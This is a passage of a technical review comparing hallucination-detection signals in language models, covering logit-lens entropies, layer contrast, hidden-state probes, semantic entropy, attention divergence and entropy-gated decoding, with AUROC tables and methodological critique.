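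### How TriLens uses entropy from every layer

Yang and colleagues built the TriLens detector to test whether entropies from inside the network reveal errors that the output does not. At every layer, it applies the logit lens to the attention update, the feed-forward update and the residual stream after both updates. It keeps only the entropy of each resulting distribution, which gives three numbers per layer.

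The distribution computed from each update shows which words that update would make more likely by itself. It is not a real prediction of the next word, because an update is not a complete state. Attention mostly brings in information from the context, while the feed-forward part is thought to retrieve stored facts. Yang and colleagues expected entropy to fall quickly through the layers if the two updates agreed, and to stay higher if they conflicted.

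A small neural network takes these entropies and predicts whether the answer is a hallucination. Yang and colleagues tested it on instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which gave it 84, 96 and 126 inputs. They used four question sets:

- HaluEval, which supplies correct and hallucinated answers
- SQuAD2.0, which asks about passages that sometimes lack the answer
- HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts
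- TriviaQA

Each set had 10,000 examples, half of them wrong, and 80% went into training.

TriLens had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94 and was the best of seven detectors in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen on TriviaQA, where a probe of hidden states scored 0.83 and TriLens 0.81. Length-normalised entropy, which uses only the model's output, scored 0.59 to 0.74. TriLens's average AUROC was 0.91 when the researchers trained and tested it on the same dataset, and 0.85 when they tested it on a different one.

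They also trained the network on fewer entropies. These are averages over the 12 combinations:

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Residual-stream entropies | 0.868 |
| Residual and feed-forward entropies | 0.893 |
| Residual and attention entropies | 0.897 |
| All three | 0.909 |
| All three, plus the divergence between attention and feed-forward read-outs | 0.911 |

Adding either kind of update to the residual stream improved the result in all 12 combinations, and using all three improved it further. The divergence between a layer's two updates added only about 0.001.

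To control for TriLens's larger input, Yang and colleagues also tested three identical copies of the residual-stream entropies. With logistic regression, the average stayed at 0.814 with the copies, while TriLens reached 0.878. With the neural network, the copies helped in every combination and raised the average from 0.817 to 0.829, while TriLens reached 0.869. The larger input alone could therefore explain about a quarter of TriLens's gain with the neural network. The rest of the gain is good evidence that the three entropies complement each other, although the network scored lower in these control runs than in the main ones.

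### Adding divergence to the entropies

TriLens and DoLa both start from logit-lens distributions, so Yang and colleagues checked whether TriLens was only layer contrast in another form. They computed the divergence between each layer and the final one, then trained the same kind of network on those values and another on the divergences and entropies together. The published figures closely match their main results for Llama-3-8B, so the comparison apparently covers only that model.

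The table also includes their results for simpler entropy signals on Llama-3-8B. The "at most" values come from the best single layer, which was not the final layer on those two datasets.

| Inputs | HaluEval | SQuAD2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer entropy | at most 0.727 | at most 0.754 | 0.864 | 0.834 |
| Divergences from the final layer | 0.762 | 0.854 | 0.893 | 0.868 |
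| Residual-stream entropies, all layers | 0.871 | 0.898 | 0.912 | 0.854 |
| All TriLens entropies | 0.914 | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.886 |
| TriLens entropies and divergences | 0.916 | 0.917 | 0.942 | 0.886 |

The divergences scored 0.76 to 0.89 and the TriLens entropies 0.89 to 0.94. Using both improved the average by only 0.0007, less than the typical variation between training runs. With logistic regression, the average gain was 0.001.

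Vickers and colleagues showed that AUROC is insensitive to improvements when the first detector is already strong, and the comparison does not include log loss. It could therefore have missed a small contribution from divergence. A large contribution is unlikely, because adding the attention and feed-forward entropies to the residual entropies raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 on the same data.

On TriviaQA, however, the divergences scored higher than the residual-stream entropies, 0.868 against 0.854, which suggests that they contain information those entropies lack. The attention and feed-forward entropies may supply the same information, since the divergences no longer helped once the network had all three kinds of entropy. The advantage may also depend on the classifier, since the divergences and the residual-stream entropies both scored 0.838 with logistic regression. Yang and colleagues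 did not report a network trained on only these two sets of features, which would help show whether the divergences add information to the residual-stream entropies.

### Why the divergence fails on HaluEval

The divergences did worst on HaluEval. Yang and colleagues explain that the intermediate layers had already converged on the final prediction for both correct and hallucinated answers. The divergence is then close to zero whatever the entropy. The entropies can still differ between the two kinds of answer, so TriLens does not have this problem.

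Predictions may converge early on HaluEval because its passages contain the evidence. Chuang and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B's predictions converged early for words the model copied from the question, and the same might happen for words copied from a passage. Nobody has tested this explanation on HaluEval.

The passages also make HaluEval a doubtful test of factual recall. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that how widely the first block's attention spread over the input was enough alone to separate hallucinated from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94, because attention concentrated on the relevant words when the passage supported the answer. The effect did not appear in datasets without such a passage. A detector can therefore do well on HaluEval by checking whether an answer fits its passage, which it cannot do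 when a model answers from memory.

### What the comparison leaves open

The main limitation is that the TriLens baseline already includes the residual-stream entropy of every layer, which gives it two of the three terms in the formula for each divergence. The comparison therefore tests whether the remaining term, $H(r)$, helps. It does not test what layer contrast adds to the final layer's entropy alone, which is the signal most entropy-based decoders use.

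The layer-contrast divergences scored higher than that weaker baseline, final-layer entropy, on all four datasets. But the network had 32 divergences to learn from, while final-layer entropy was a single number. With logistic regression, the divergences scored 0.811 on HotpotQA, below the 0.864 of final-layer entropy. The two signals were also scored separately, so these results don't show how well they would work together.

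Another problem is that Yang and colleagues ran the models over prewritten answers, and those in HaluEval were not the models' own. A model may be uncertain when given a strange false answer that it would never have produced. Its own errors are probably harder to detect, because they consist of words to which it gave a fairly high probability.

The networks also trained on about 8,000 labelled answers per dataset, learning which patterns go with errors. DoLa applies one fixed formula without such training. Even if the divergences contained plenty of extra information, DoLa might not be able to use it.

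Nor did the comparison include the candidates' log-ratios. The contrast that DoLa uses to choose a word therefore remains untested in this setting.

### Evidence from models' own answers

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing these log-ratios in *LLM Microscope*. They had six models answer questions from TriviaQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and trained a random forest to predict which answers were right. The forest's inputs for each layer were the entropy, the rank of the word the model chose and that word's negative log-probability, along with some less useful features. DoLa's log-ratio for the chosen word is exactly an earlier layer's negative log-probability minus the final layer's, so it can be calculated from these inputs.

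A random forest using all layers reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU. For all six models, a forest that used only the earlier layers did better than one that used only the final layer. This suggests that earlier layers add information beyond what the output provides, although they also gave the forest many more inputs. Liu and colleagues did not test entropy and the word-specific features separately, so the improvement could have come from either.

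On TriviaQA, the most important individual features were still the entropy and negative log-probability of the final layer. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) likewise found that uncertainty separated right from wrong predictions most clearly at the final layer, with a similar pattern several layers earlier. Much of the information in the earlier layers may therefore already be available from the output.

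Liu and colleagues also tested a measure from earlier research, the divergence between the distributions just before and just after each feed-forward update. It had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77 on TriviaQA but only 0.54 to 0.56, barely better than chance, on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. How well a divergence works can therefore depend on the kind of question.

Studies disagree about whether predictions settle earlier or later when a model's answer is wrong. In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested five models on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. They used the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer. The probability of the eventual answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. Models tended to settle later on wrong answers, but the link was weak.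 Of the correlations, 97% were positive, but 80% were below 0.30.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* instead found that late settling was associated with correct answers. Chen and colleagues measured the share of tokens in each solution whose distributions came close to the final one only in roughly the last 15% of layers. They tested eight model variants on four sets of mathematics and science problems, sampling 25 solutions per problem. They then sorted the solutions into five groups by this share and correlated it with accuracy. The average correlation was 0.69, compared with 0.57 for low entropy.

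The divergence-based measure beat entropy in 20 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark and lost in the other 12. That could mean the two signals capture different things, but correlations over five groups are noisy, and Chen and colleagues never combined the signals. Their result also concerns whole solutions. Ordinary connecting words settled early and the results of calculations settled late, so a high share of late-settling words may show that a solution contains more real calculation, but it does not imply that a particular late-settling word is more likely to be right.

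### A test at fixed confidence

*Reliable Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether layers add information to the output, though in a different kind of model, one that fills in hidden tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. The researchers hid the digits of the final answer and some earlier digits in 2,000 worked arithmetic problems, then had the model predict them. For each answer digit, they counted how many consecutive layers, ending with the last, had the same top prediction.

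He and colleagues then compared predictions with similar final-layer confidence. Among the Dream model's predictions with a final probability between 0.6 and 0.7, 26.5% were wrong when at least the last two layers agreed, but only 4.6% when at least the last ten did. Confidence varies little within such a narrow band, so it is unlikely to explain most of this difference. Here, agreement between layers added information that confidence did not provide, and they showed this without training a classifier.

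Above a probability of 0.95, longer agreement made almost no difference because nearly all predictions were already right. This suggests that agreement is unlikely to help detect confident errors, though confident factual errors may behave differently from errors in arithmetic.

Digits that reached the top only in the last few layers were wrong more often, which conflicts with how DoLa scores them. Such digits have usually gained much of their probability late, and DoLa rewards late gains. He and colleagues also measured how far a digit's probability fell from its peak in the agreeing layers to the final layer. Among digits with five to eight agreeing layers, the error rate rose from 4.6% for small drops to 23.7% for large ones. This result is more consistent with DoLa, which would give digits with large drops a low score.

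But some of that increase may come from lower final confidence. The researchers pooled predictions with final probabilities from 0.6 to 0.9, and a drop of 0.32 or more is possible only if the final probability is 0.68 or less, so drops that large occur only among the less confident predictions.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested what DoLa-style contrast reveals beyond output entropy about a language model's own factual answers. To test this, a researcher could have the model answer questions from memory with greedy decoding, then grade the answers. At the first token that names the answer, the researcher would record the entropy, the chosen token's log-probability, the divergence between the final layer's prediction and that of DoLa's early layer, and the chosen token's log-ratio between those two layers.

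A flexible classifier would then predict errors from the entropy and log-probability alone, and a second would also use the two contrast signals. Comparing their log loss on new questions would show whether contrast adds information. A third classifier could use the entropy of DoLa's early layer instead of the contrast signals. If it did as well as the second, any gain would come from using an earlier layer and not from contrasting it with the final one.

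This would settle whether contrast helps to detect errors, but a decoder also has to find the right word. The researcher could therefore take the steps at which the correct token passes the plausibility filter, including those where greedy decoding already chooses it, and fit

$$P(v \text{ is correct}) \propto p_L(v)^{\beta_1}\left(\frac{p_L(v)}{p_{\ell^*}(v)}\right)^{\beta_2}$$

over the tokens that pass. Greedy decoding corresponds to a positive $\beta_1$ with $\beta_2 = 0$, and DoLa to $\beta_1 = 0$ with $\beta_2 = 1$. If including $\beta_2$ does not improve predictions on new questions, the contrast adds nothing to the final probabilities. A negative $\beta_2$ would mean that, of two candidates with the same final probability, the one that rose later is less likely to be correct.

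Both tests should report low-entropy answers separately, since those contain the errors that entropy misses. Huang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that layer contrast will catch these errors, because confident answers in Mistral-7B rose sharply in the last layers whether they were right or wrong.

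## Which signals from different parts of the model add information?

Token entropy and layer contrast both depend on the final next-token distribution, so their overlap is unsurprising. Signals from hidden states, attention and repeated sampling are less closely related to that distribution. In some tests, a probe of hidden states detected errors that entropy missed. But most published gains from combining two signals are less than 0.04 AUROC over the better signal, and some combinations did worse than one signal alone.

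### Semantic entropy and a correctness probe

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues combined semantic entropy with a probe trained to predict whether the model's answer is correct. They gave four models 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical exam questions. Each model answered every question once at a temperature of 0.1, and another language model graded that answer. The model then wrote ten more answers at a temperature of 1, which the researchers used to compute semantic entropy.

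The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token before the answer began. It therefore predicts whether the model is about to get a question wrong, without using the answer itself. A second logistic regression combined the probe's score with semantic entropy. These are the AUROCs on the 150 TriviaQA questions kept for testing:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both | Rank correlation of the two signals |
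|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.50 |

The moderate correlations don't predict the gains, although Phillips and colleagues take them as a sign that the signals are complementary. Qwen has the highest correlation and the largest gain over semantic entropy (0.066), while Llama and Ministral have nearly the same correlation but got worse.

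Their better evidence comes from confident errors. On TriviaQA, many of Qwen's answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of about zero. The probe's scores for these answers varied widely, and the wrong ones often scored as riskier. Entropy hardly varies within this group, so it can't explain the difference in scores. The researchers show this in a plot, without an AUROC for the group, and Qwen is the model on which the probe worked best.

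The combined scores are less convincing. In the paper's full results, the combination had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in only 5 of the 12 pairings of model and question set, three with Qwen and two with Gemma. The paper nevertheless reports consistent gains over the entropy baselines.

Adding a second signal can't remove information, so the losses probably come from how the combining classifier learned its weights. Phillips and colleagues trained it on the same 700 answers as the probe, so it probably gave the probe too much weight. Out-of-fold stacking would have prevented this. The researchers acknowledge the problem but call the bias mild because they regularised both classifiers strongly.

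Ministral's results on MedicalQA suggest that the loss from combining signals is not always mild. Semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.772 and the probe alone had 0.569, but the combination had only 0.628. Replacing the combining classifier with a small neural network trained on the same split gave 0.581.

Phillips and colleagues single out MedicalQA as an exception. On that dataset, adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help the system keep its error rate close to a chosen target. They suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is rarely right. The models answered only 17–23% of the questions correctly, which left the probe with roughly 120 to 160 correct answers to learn from.

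AUROC can also hide a benefit. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved the selective-answering curve, reducing its excess area over a perfect ranking from 0.132 to 0.114. With entropy alone, the system could not get its error rate below 15% unless it declined almost every question, because some of the answers with the lowest entropy were wrong. Adding the probe moved some of these errors out of the group ranked safest. The probe would therefore be useful to a system that answers only when it is very likely to be right.

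### Likelihood, entropy and hidden states in one detector

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HaluNet*, trained one small neural network on three signals from each answer token: its log-likelihood, the token entropy and the hidden state at layer 20. (This is a different group from the Tong and colleagues who wrote *When the Wrong Key Wins*.) The network processes each signal separately, then merges the results. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 answers per question set, labelled by a language model, and tested it on Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

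They also trained versions with only some of the signals. Combining several signals worked better than using any one alone, and hidden states contributed the most. Log-likelihood and entropy were partly redundant, as expected when a model nearly always chooses its top word. In the earlier example about Australia's capital, the flat distribution has both a higher entropy than the peaked one and a higher negative log-probability for its top word (1.32 bits against 0.09).

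The table gives AUROCs for complete detectors when the models answered without a supporting passage. NQ stands for Natural Questions.

| Model and question set | Log-likelihood | Entropy | Logistic regression | HaluNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, SQuAD | 0.641 | 0.710 | 0.804 | 0.810 |
| Llama3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.622 | 0.711 | 0.900 | 0.922 |
| Llama3-8B, NQ | 0.593 | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.779 |
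| Qwen3-14B, SQuAD | 0.642 | 0.706 | 0.753 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.601 | 0.787 | 0.846 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.804 | 0.810 |

HaluNet beats entropy by 0.05 to 0.21, but this comparison overstates what the hidden states add, because HaluNet was trained on thousands of labelled answers and the entropy score used none. A logistic regression trained on labelled answers comes within 0.01 of HaluNet in four of the six rows, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on HaluNet's more elaborate design.

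The advantage also shrinks on new kinds of question. HaluNet's Qwen detector, trained on TriviaQA and tested on SQuAD, had an AUROC of 0.708, almost the same as that of entropy, which needs no training. The Llama detectors transferred better and beat entropy by at least 0.06 AUROC on every set.

### Signals from the same hidden states

Each layer of a transformer only adds an update to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, measured how much a detector gains by using several layers. They ran prewritten right and wrong answers from three datasets through three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a separate probe on every layer, chose the five best layers by cross-validation and averaged those probes' predictions.

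The average improved on the best single layer in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but only by 0.0004 to 0.0086. The mean AUROC rose from 0.952 to 0.954. This gain is far smaller than what TriLens gained by separating the attention and feed-forward entropies. Averaging is still useful because the best layer differs from model to model, and the average does about as well without anyone having to identify that layer.

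Lee and colleagues also examined what a probe uses within one layer. If $\mu_1$ is the average hidden state for wrong answers and $\mu_0$ the average for right ones, the mean shift is

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

A detector that used only a state's position along the mean-shift direction had an AUROC of 0.834, while an unregularised logistic regression on the whole state reached 0.928. When the researchers removed that direction, the AUROC fell to 0.499, which they take as evidence that the signal is mostly this one shift.

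That last result is nearly guaranteed, however, because once the mean shift is removed, right and wrong answers have the same average in every remaining direction, and a linear classifier has almost nothing left to separate them. These other directions are useless alone, but they raise the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.928 when the classifier also has the mean shift. Such synergy can arise when one direction contains the error signal plus noise and another contains only the same noise. The second direction can't predict errors, but subtracting it from the first removes the noise.

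These results apply only to prewritten answers. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues applied the mean-shift direction from prewritten TruthfulQA answers to 817 answers the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. The mean shifts for the two kinds of answer were almost perpendicular. A probe trained on generated answers might still work, as Phillips and colleagues' correctness probe did, but a detector that scores well on prewritten answers may not detect a model's own errors.

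Tong and colleagues found a similarly small gain from combining two detectors that both use hidden states. One is the perturbation detector, which removes influential words from the question, and the other is a probe of the states for the unchanged text. These are the AUROCs on GSM8K, averaged over six random splits:

| Model | Perturbation | Hidden-state probe | Both | Gain over the better one |
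|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.747 | 0.011 |
| Mistral | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.761 | 0.014 |
| Qwen | 0.740 | 0.720 | 0.744 | 0.004 |

They conclude that the two signals overlap substantially. Adding SelfCheckGPT to the same perturbation detector produced a larger gain than adding the probe, although SelfCheckGPT was the harder baseline to beat. This suggests that sampling more answers provides evidence that a second measurement of the hidden states does not.

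The exact figures depend on the set-up. In their main comparison of detectors, Tong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.806 for the same type of probe on Llama and GSM8K, higher than the combined 0.747 in the table. The fusion experiment is therefore better evidence of how much the signals overlap than of the best achievable score.

### Do uncertainty and correctness use the same features?

If a model represented its uncertainty and errors in the same way internally, a probe for errors would add little information beyond entropy. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated this using sparse autoencoders in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* These networks rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few active features, chosen from tens of thousands. Each feature is more likely than a single entry of the hidden state to correspond to a recognisable concept.

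They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on about 7,000 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU and computed the entropy over the four answer options. They classed the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. They then looked for features that were more active in uncertain, correct answers than in confident, correct ones, and separately for features that were more active in confident, wrong answers than in confident, correct ones.

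This produced three groups of features. To find out what each group does, the researchers set features to zero while the model was answering. These are the results for Llama:

| Feature group | More active when the model is | Features found | Effect of suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure uncertainty | Unsure but right | 700 | The worst single feature cut accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Pure incorrectness | Sure but wrong | 255 | Almost none: an average change of −0.03 points |
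| Confounded | Either of these | 102 | Suppressing 55 selected features raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut entropy by 75% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the model. The pure incorrectness features are another signal that accompanies errors without causing them, as far as this kind of suppression can show. Suppressing a matched set of random features had almost no effect on accuracy or entropy.

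Suppressing the confounded features lowered entropy far more than it corrected errors. On Gemma, suppressing 39 of them almost halved entropy but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, or about 14 of the 7,021 test questions. The researchers had kept only features that reduced entropy without lowering accuracy when suppressed individually. An intervention can make a model much more confident even as its accuracy drops sharply: when they dropped the accuracy condition for Llama, entropy fell about as much as before, but accuracy fell by 10.8 points.

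The groups are also less distinct than their names suggest. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead of leaving out the middle half, only 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features kept that label, and most became confounded. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some may have entered a group by chance.

Patel and colleagues tested features and output entropy separately but never put them into the same classifier, so the study doesn't show whether they complement each other. Three confounded features from layer 18 predicted whether Llama's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.805 for output entropy. Confounded features are more active in confident errors than in confident correct answers, so they could contain information that entropy lacks. The pure incorrectness features, which seem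 the most obvious ones to combine with entropy, were close to chance at predicting correctness.

### Attention with and without an evidence passage

At each step, an attention head assigns the available tokens weights that sum to one, so we can compute the entropy of these weights too. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* reports this entropy at the last token of prewritten answers, averaged over the heads of one block. The first block's entropy separated right from wrong answers well on HaluEval, which supplies a passage containing the evidence.

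On datasets without such a passage, the signal was much weaker, even with the best of three blocks chosen for each model. The AUROC was 0.49 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, 0.58 to 0.69 on claims about Wikipedia facts, and 0.64 to 0.77 on simple statements about topics such as capitals and chemical symbols.

The paper calls attention entropy complementary to a probe of hidden states, but does not support this with a combined detector. The probe alone scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval, so attention entropy could have added almost nothing there.

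Attention can still be informative without a passage if a detector treats the heads separately. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each head's weights $a$ over $T$ tokens are from uniform:

$$D(a) = \log T - H(a)$$

With eight tokens, the divergence is 0 bits if the head gives them equal weight and 3 bits if it attends to only one. Attention entropy can be higher when there are more tokens, and subtracting it from $\log T$ also accounts for this. Van Dijk averaged each head's divergence over the answer tokens, then trained a logistic regression on the averages from all the heads to predict whether the model's answer was correct.

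This detector had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.89 to 0.91 on TruthfulQA for three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The TruthfulQA result is less certain because it comes from only 216 questions. The detector may have done better than the block average partly because some heads concentrate when the model is right and others when it is wrong. Averaging these heads would cancel the signal, but a trained classifier can give them opposite weights.

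The heads were highly redundant with one another. When van Dijk removed the 50 heads with the largest weights and retrained the classifier, its AUROC on TriviaQA rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872. It is less clear whether attention adds anything to hidden states, and only a combined detector could settle that. In a comparison with published results for Llama-3.2-3B, the attention detector did slightly worse than a hidden-state probe on TriviaQA (0.835 against 0.850) and better on TruthfulQA (0.906 against 0.823). Attention outputs feed into the residual stream, so a probe of later layers may already have access to much of this information.

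### When a second signal helps

A second signal can most easily produce a large gain when the first is weak. Phillips and colleagues added the correctness probe to three signals of different strength, including the average negative log-likelihood of the answer tokens and a probe trained to predict whether semantic entropy would be high, which avoids the computation needed for sampling. The table shows AUROCs averaged over all 12 combinations of model and question set. The correctness probe alone averaged 0.727.

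| First signal | Alone | With the correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.643 | 0.731 |
| Probe for semantic entropy | 0.693 | 0.739 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.763 | 0.758 |

Combining the probe with negative log-likelihood scores 0.088 higher than negative log-likelihood alone, but only 0.004 higher than the probe alone. Nearly all of the 0.088 gain therefore comes from the probe being the better detector, rather than from combining the two signals. A paper that reports only the gain over the weaker signal can make a nearly redundant pair look complementary.

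Sometimes the first signal is weak because of how the researchers ran the test. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, output entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.529. A model's uncertainty about answers someone else wrote may be a poor indicator of whether they are true. In such a test, almost any working probe would appear to add a lot to entropy.

Training a probe on graded answers can also produce large gains. The two probes in Phillips and colleagues' study both use the hidden state just before the answer, but one was trained on graded answers and the other on semantic entropy. Training on graded answers raised the average AUROC from 0.745 to 0.801 on TriviaQA and from 0.610 to 0.659 on MedicalQA, but made almost no difference on BioASQ (0.723 and 0.721). Graded answers can thus help a probe use information that an entropy-based score doesn't capture.

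A second signal that performs close to chance usually adds little, though it may still help if it is informative in combination with the first. This may explain why Tong and colleagues saw no gain from adding SelfCheckGPT to the perturbation detector on ScientistQA. In their main comparison, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was only 0.580 on ScientistQA, against 0.790 on GSM8K.

They propose a more general explanation, that different detectors suit different causes of error. They sorted the errors by testing whether the model had the relevant knowledge and by asking each question six more times. When the model had the knowledge, they blamed a distracting association in the question if it failed at least five times, and unstable reasoning if it failed two to four times. The other two categories are missing knowledge and wrong knowledge. Perturbation should work best on distraction and sampling on unstable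 reasoning, so combining them should help most where both causes are common.

GSM8K fits this account, since 47% of its errors were classified as distraction and 20% as unstable reasoning. The pattern is much weaker across benchmarks. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. DROP questions require reading a passage and often doing arithmetic.

| | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
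| Perturbation | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.747 | 0.919 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.646 | 0.873 | 0.806 | 0.826 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 | 0.747 | 0.790 | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 | 0.708 | 0.503 | 0.752 |
| Share of errors due to distraction | 35% | 11% | 47% | 57% |

Perturbation did best on TriviaQA, where distraction was rarest and wrong knowledge accounted for 48% of errors. Tong and colleagues warn that the shares of each error type are not strictly comparable across benchmarks, because they tested knowledge differently on each one. No one can yet use these categories to predict which pair of signals will work on a new task.

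Rankings also change beyond these four benchmarks. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors under one procedure on 17 datasets, including summaries, computer code and tool use, with four main models from the Llama and Qwen families. How well a detector worked depended on both the task and the model, and the model's own stated confidence was especially variable. Detectors with access to hidden states or attention scored highest, but that access did not guarantee an improvement. A researcher therefore can't assume that the better signal in a pair, or the gain from combining the two, will stay the same when the model or the task changes.

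## How can one signal decide when, where and how strongly another acts?

Many hybrid decoders use one signal as a gate, which controls a correction computed from another signal. The score of a candidate token $v$ is then

$$s(v) = \log p_L(v) + w(g)\,c(v)$$

The first term is the ordinary final-layer log-probability. The correction $c(v)$ raises some candidates and lowers others, for example by comparing two layers. The weight $w(g)$ depends on the gate signal $g$, such as token entropy. The gate determines when the correction applies if the weight is either 0 or one fixed number, and how strongly it applies if the weight varies continuously. A gate signal can also determine where the correction comes from, by setting which layer is compared with the final one. Other decoders, such as CoCoA, mainly merge their signals into one score per candidate, though CoCoA also has a gated variant.

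Token entropy can't show which word is right, so using it as a gate helps only if the correction is more reliable at some steps than others and entropy identifies those steps.

### A confident and an uncertain step

Suppose a decoder must choose between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its correction favours one of them by 4 bits, so a weight of 1 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 16. The table compares this fixed weight with a weight equal to the token entropy in bits. The correction favours Canberra in the top two rows and mistakenly favours Sydney in the bottom row.

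| | Canberra before | Entropy, bits | Canberra after, weight 1 | Canberra after, entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure and wrong | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Confident and right | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.71 |

When the model is unsure, the two weights give almost the same result. When the model is confident, the fixed weight repairs the wrong answer but also breaks the right one, and the entropy weight does neither. Both confident rows have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so no weight based on entropy alone could repair the wrong answer without breaking the right one.

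Weighting the correction by entropy makes a confident prediction even harder to overturn, because the prediction already has a large lead and its low entropy gives the correction less weight. To reverse a lead of 0.90 to 0.10, the correction has to favour the other word by a factor of 9 if the weight is 1, but by a factor of about 108 if the weight is the entropy. For a lead of 0.55 to 0.45, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough in both cases.

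### Scaling a contrast by entropy

*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a model with a version of itself damaged by masking retrieval heads, which are attention heads that copy information from earlier text. To find these heads, the researchers hid a short answer in a long, unrelated text, asked the model for it and measured what share of the answer's tokens each head copied. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best head scored 0.94, the tenth 0.44 and the fiftieth 0.09.

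Masking a head sets its output to zero. In one example from the NQ-Swap benchmark, a passage says that Addie Horton won the most Gold Glove awards at shortstop. The benchmark's makers had substituted this name for the real one. The intact model answered with Horton, as the passage required, while the masked model named another player from the passage. Across the benchmark, accuracy was 60.6% for the intact model, 42.9% with ten retrieval heads masked, and 61.4% with ten random heads masked.

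DeCoRe runs both versions of the model at each step and favours words that the masked version finds less likely:

$$s(v) = \log p_{\text{base}}(v) + H(p_{\text{base}})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{base}}(v)}{p_{\text{masked}}(v)}$$

The weight is the token entropy of the intact model. Gema and colleagues also tested a version with a fixed weight, which helps separate the effect of the contrast from the effect of the gate. The table shows average scores across several benchmarks in each group.

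| | Greedy | Fixed weight | Entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: faithfulness to a text or instruction | 60.4 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| 8B: finding an answer among ten passages | 47.3 | 49.0 | 49.1 |
| 8B: factual questions without a passage | 39.7 | 40.7 | 41.4 |
| 8B: multi-step questions | 37.7 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| 8B: overall | 46.3 | 48.1 | 48.7 |
| 70B: overall | 54.8 | 54.8 | 55.0 |

On the 8B model, the contrast with a fixed weight accounted for about three quarters of the overall gain. Scaling the weight by entropy helped most on MemoTrap, which tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a familiar phrase. Accuracy there was 65.9% with greedy decoding, 69.5% with the fixed weight and 74.1% with the entropy-scaled weight.

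The gain on factual questions is less convincing. All of the entropy weight's improvement over the fixed weight comes from TruthfulQA, mainly its written answers. The share of these answers that were both true and informative rose from 48.7% to 53.0%, but refusals fell from 41.7% to 38.7% and the share of true answers fell slightly. On TriviaQA and on Natural Questions without a passage, the entropy weight scored about half a point below the fixed weight and slightly below greedy decoding. Gema and colleagues call the gains in factual recall marginal. They explain that retrieval heads mostly move information from the context, while factual recall depends on other parts of the network.

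The difference between the two weights is also uncertain. The researchers tried ten numbers of masked heads, from 10 to 100. For the entropy version, the published score on each task is almost always the one from the best-scoring number, which was apparently chosen on the same questions used to compute the score. They tested the significance of this version's results against other methods, but not against the fixed weight.

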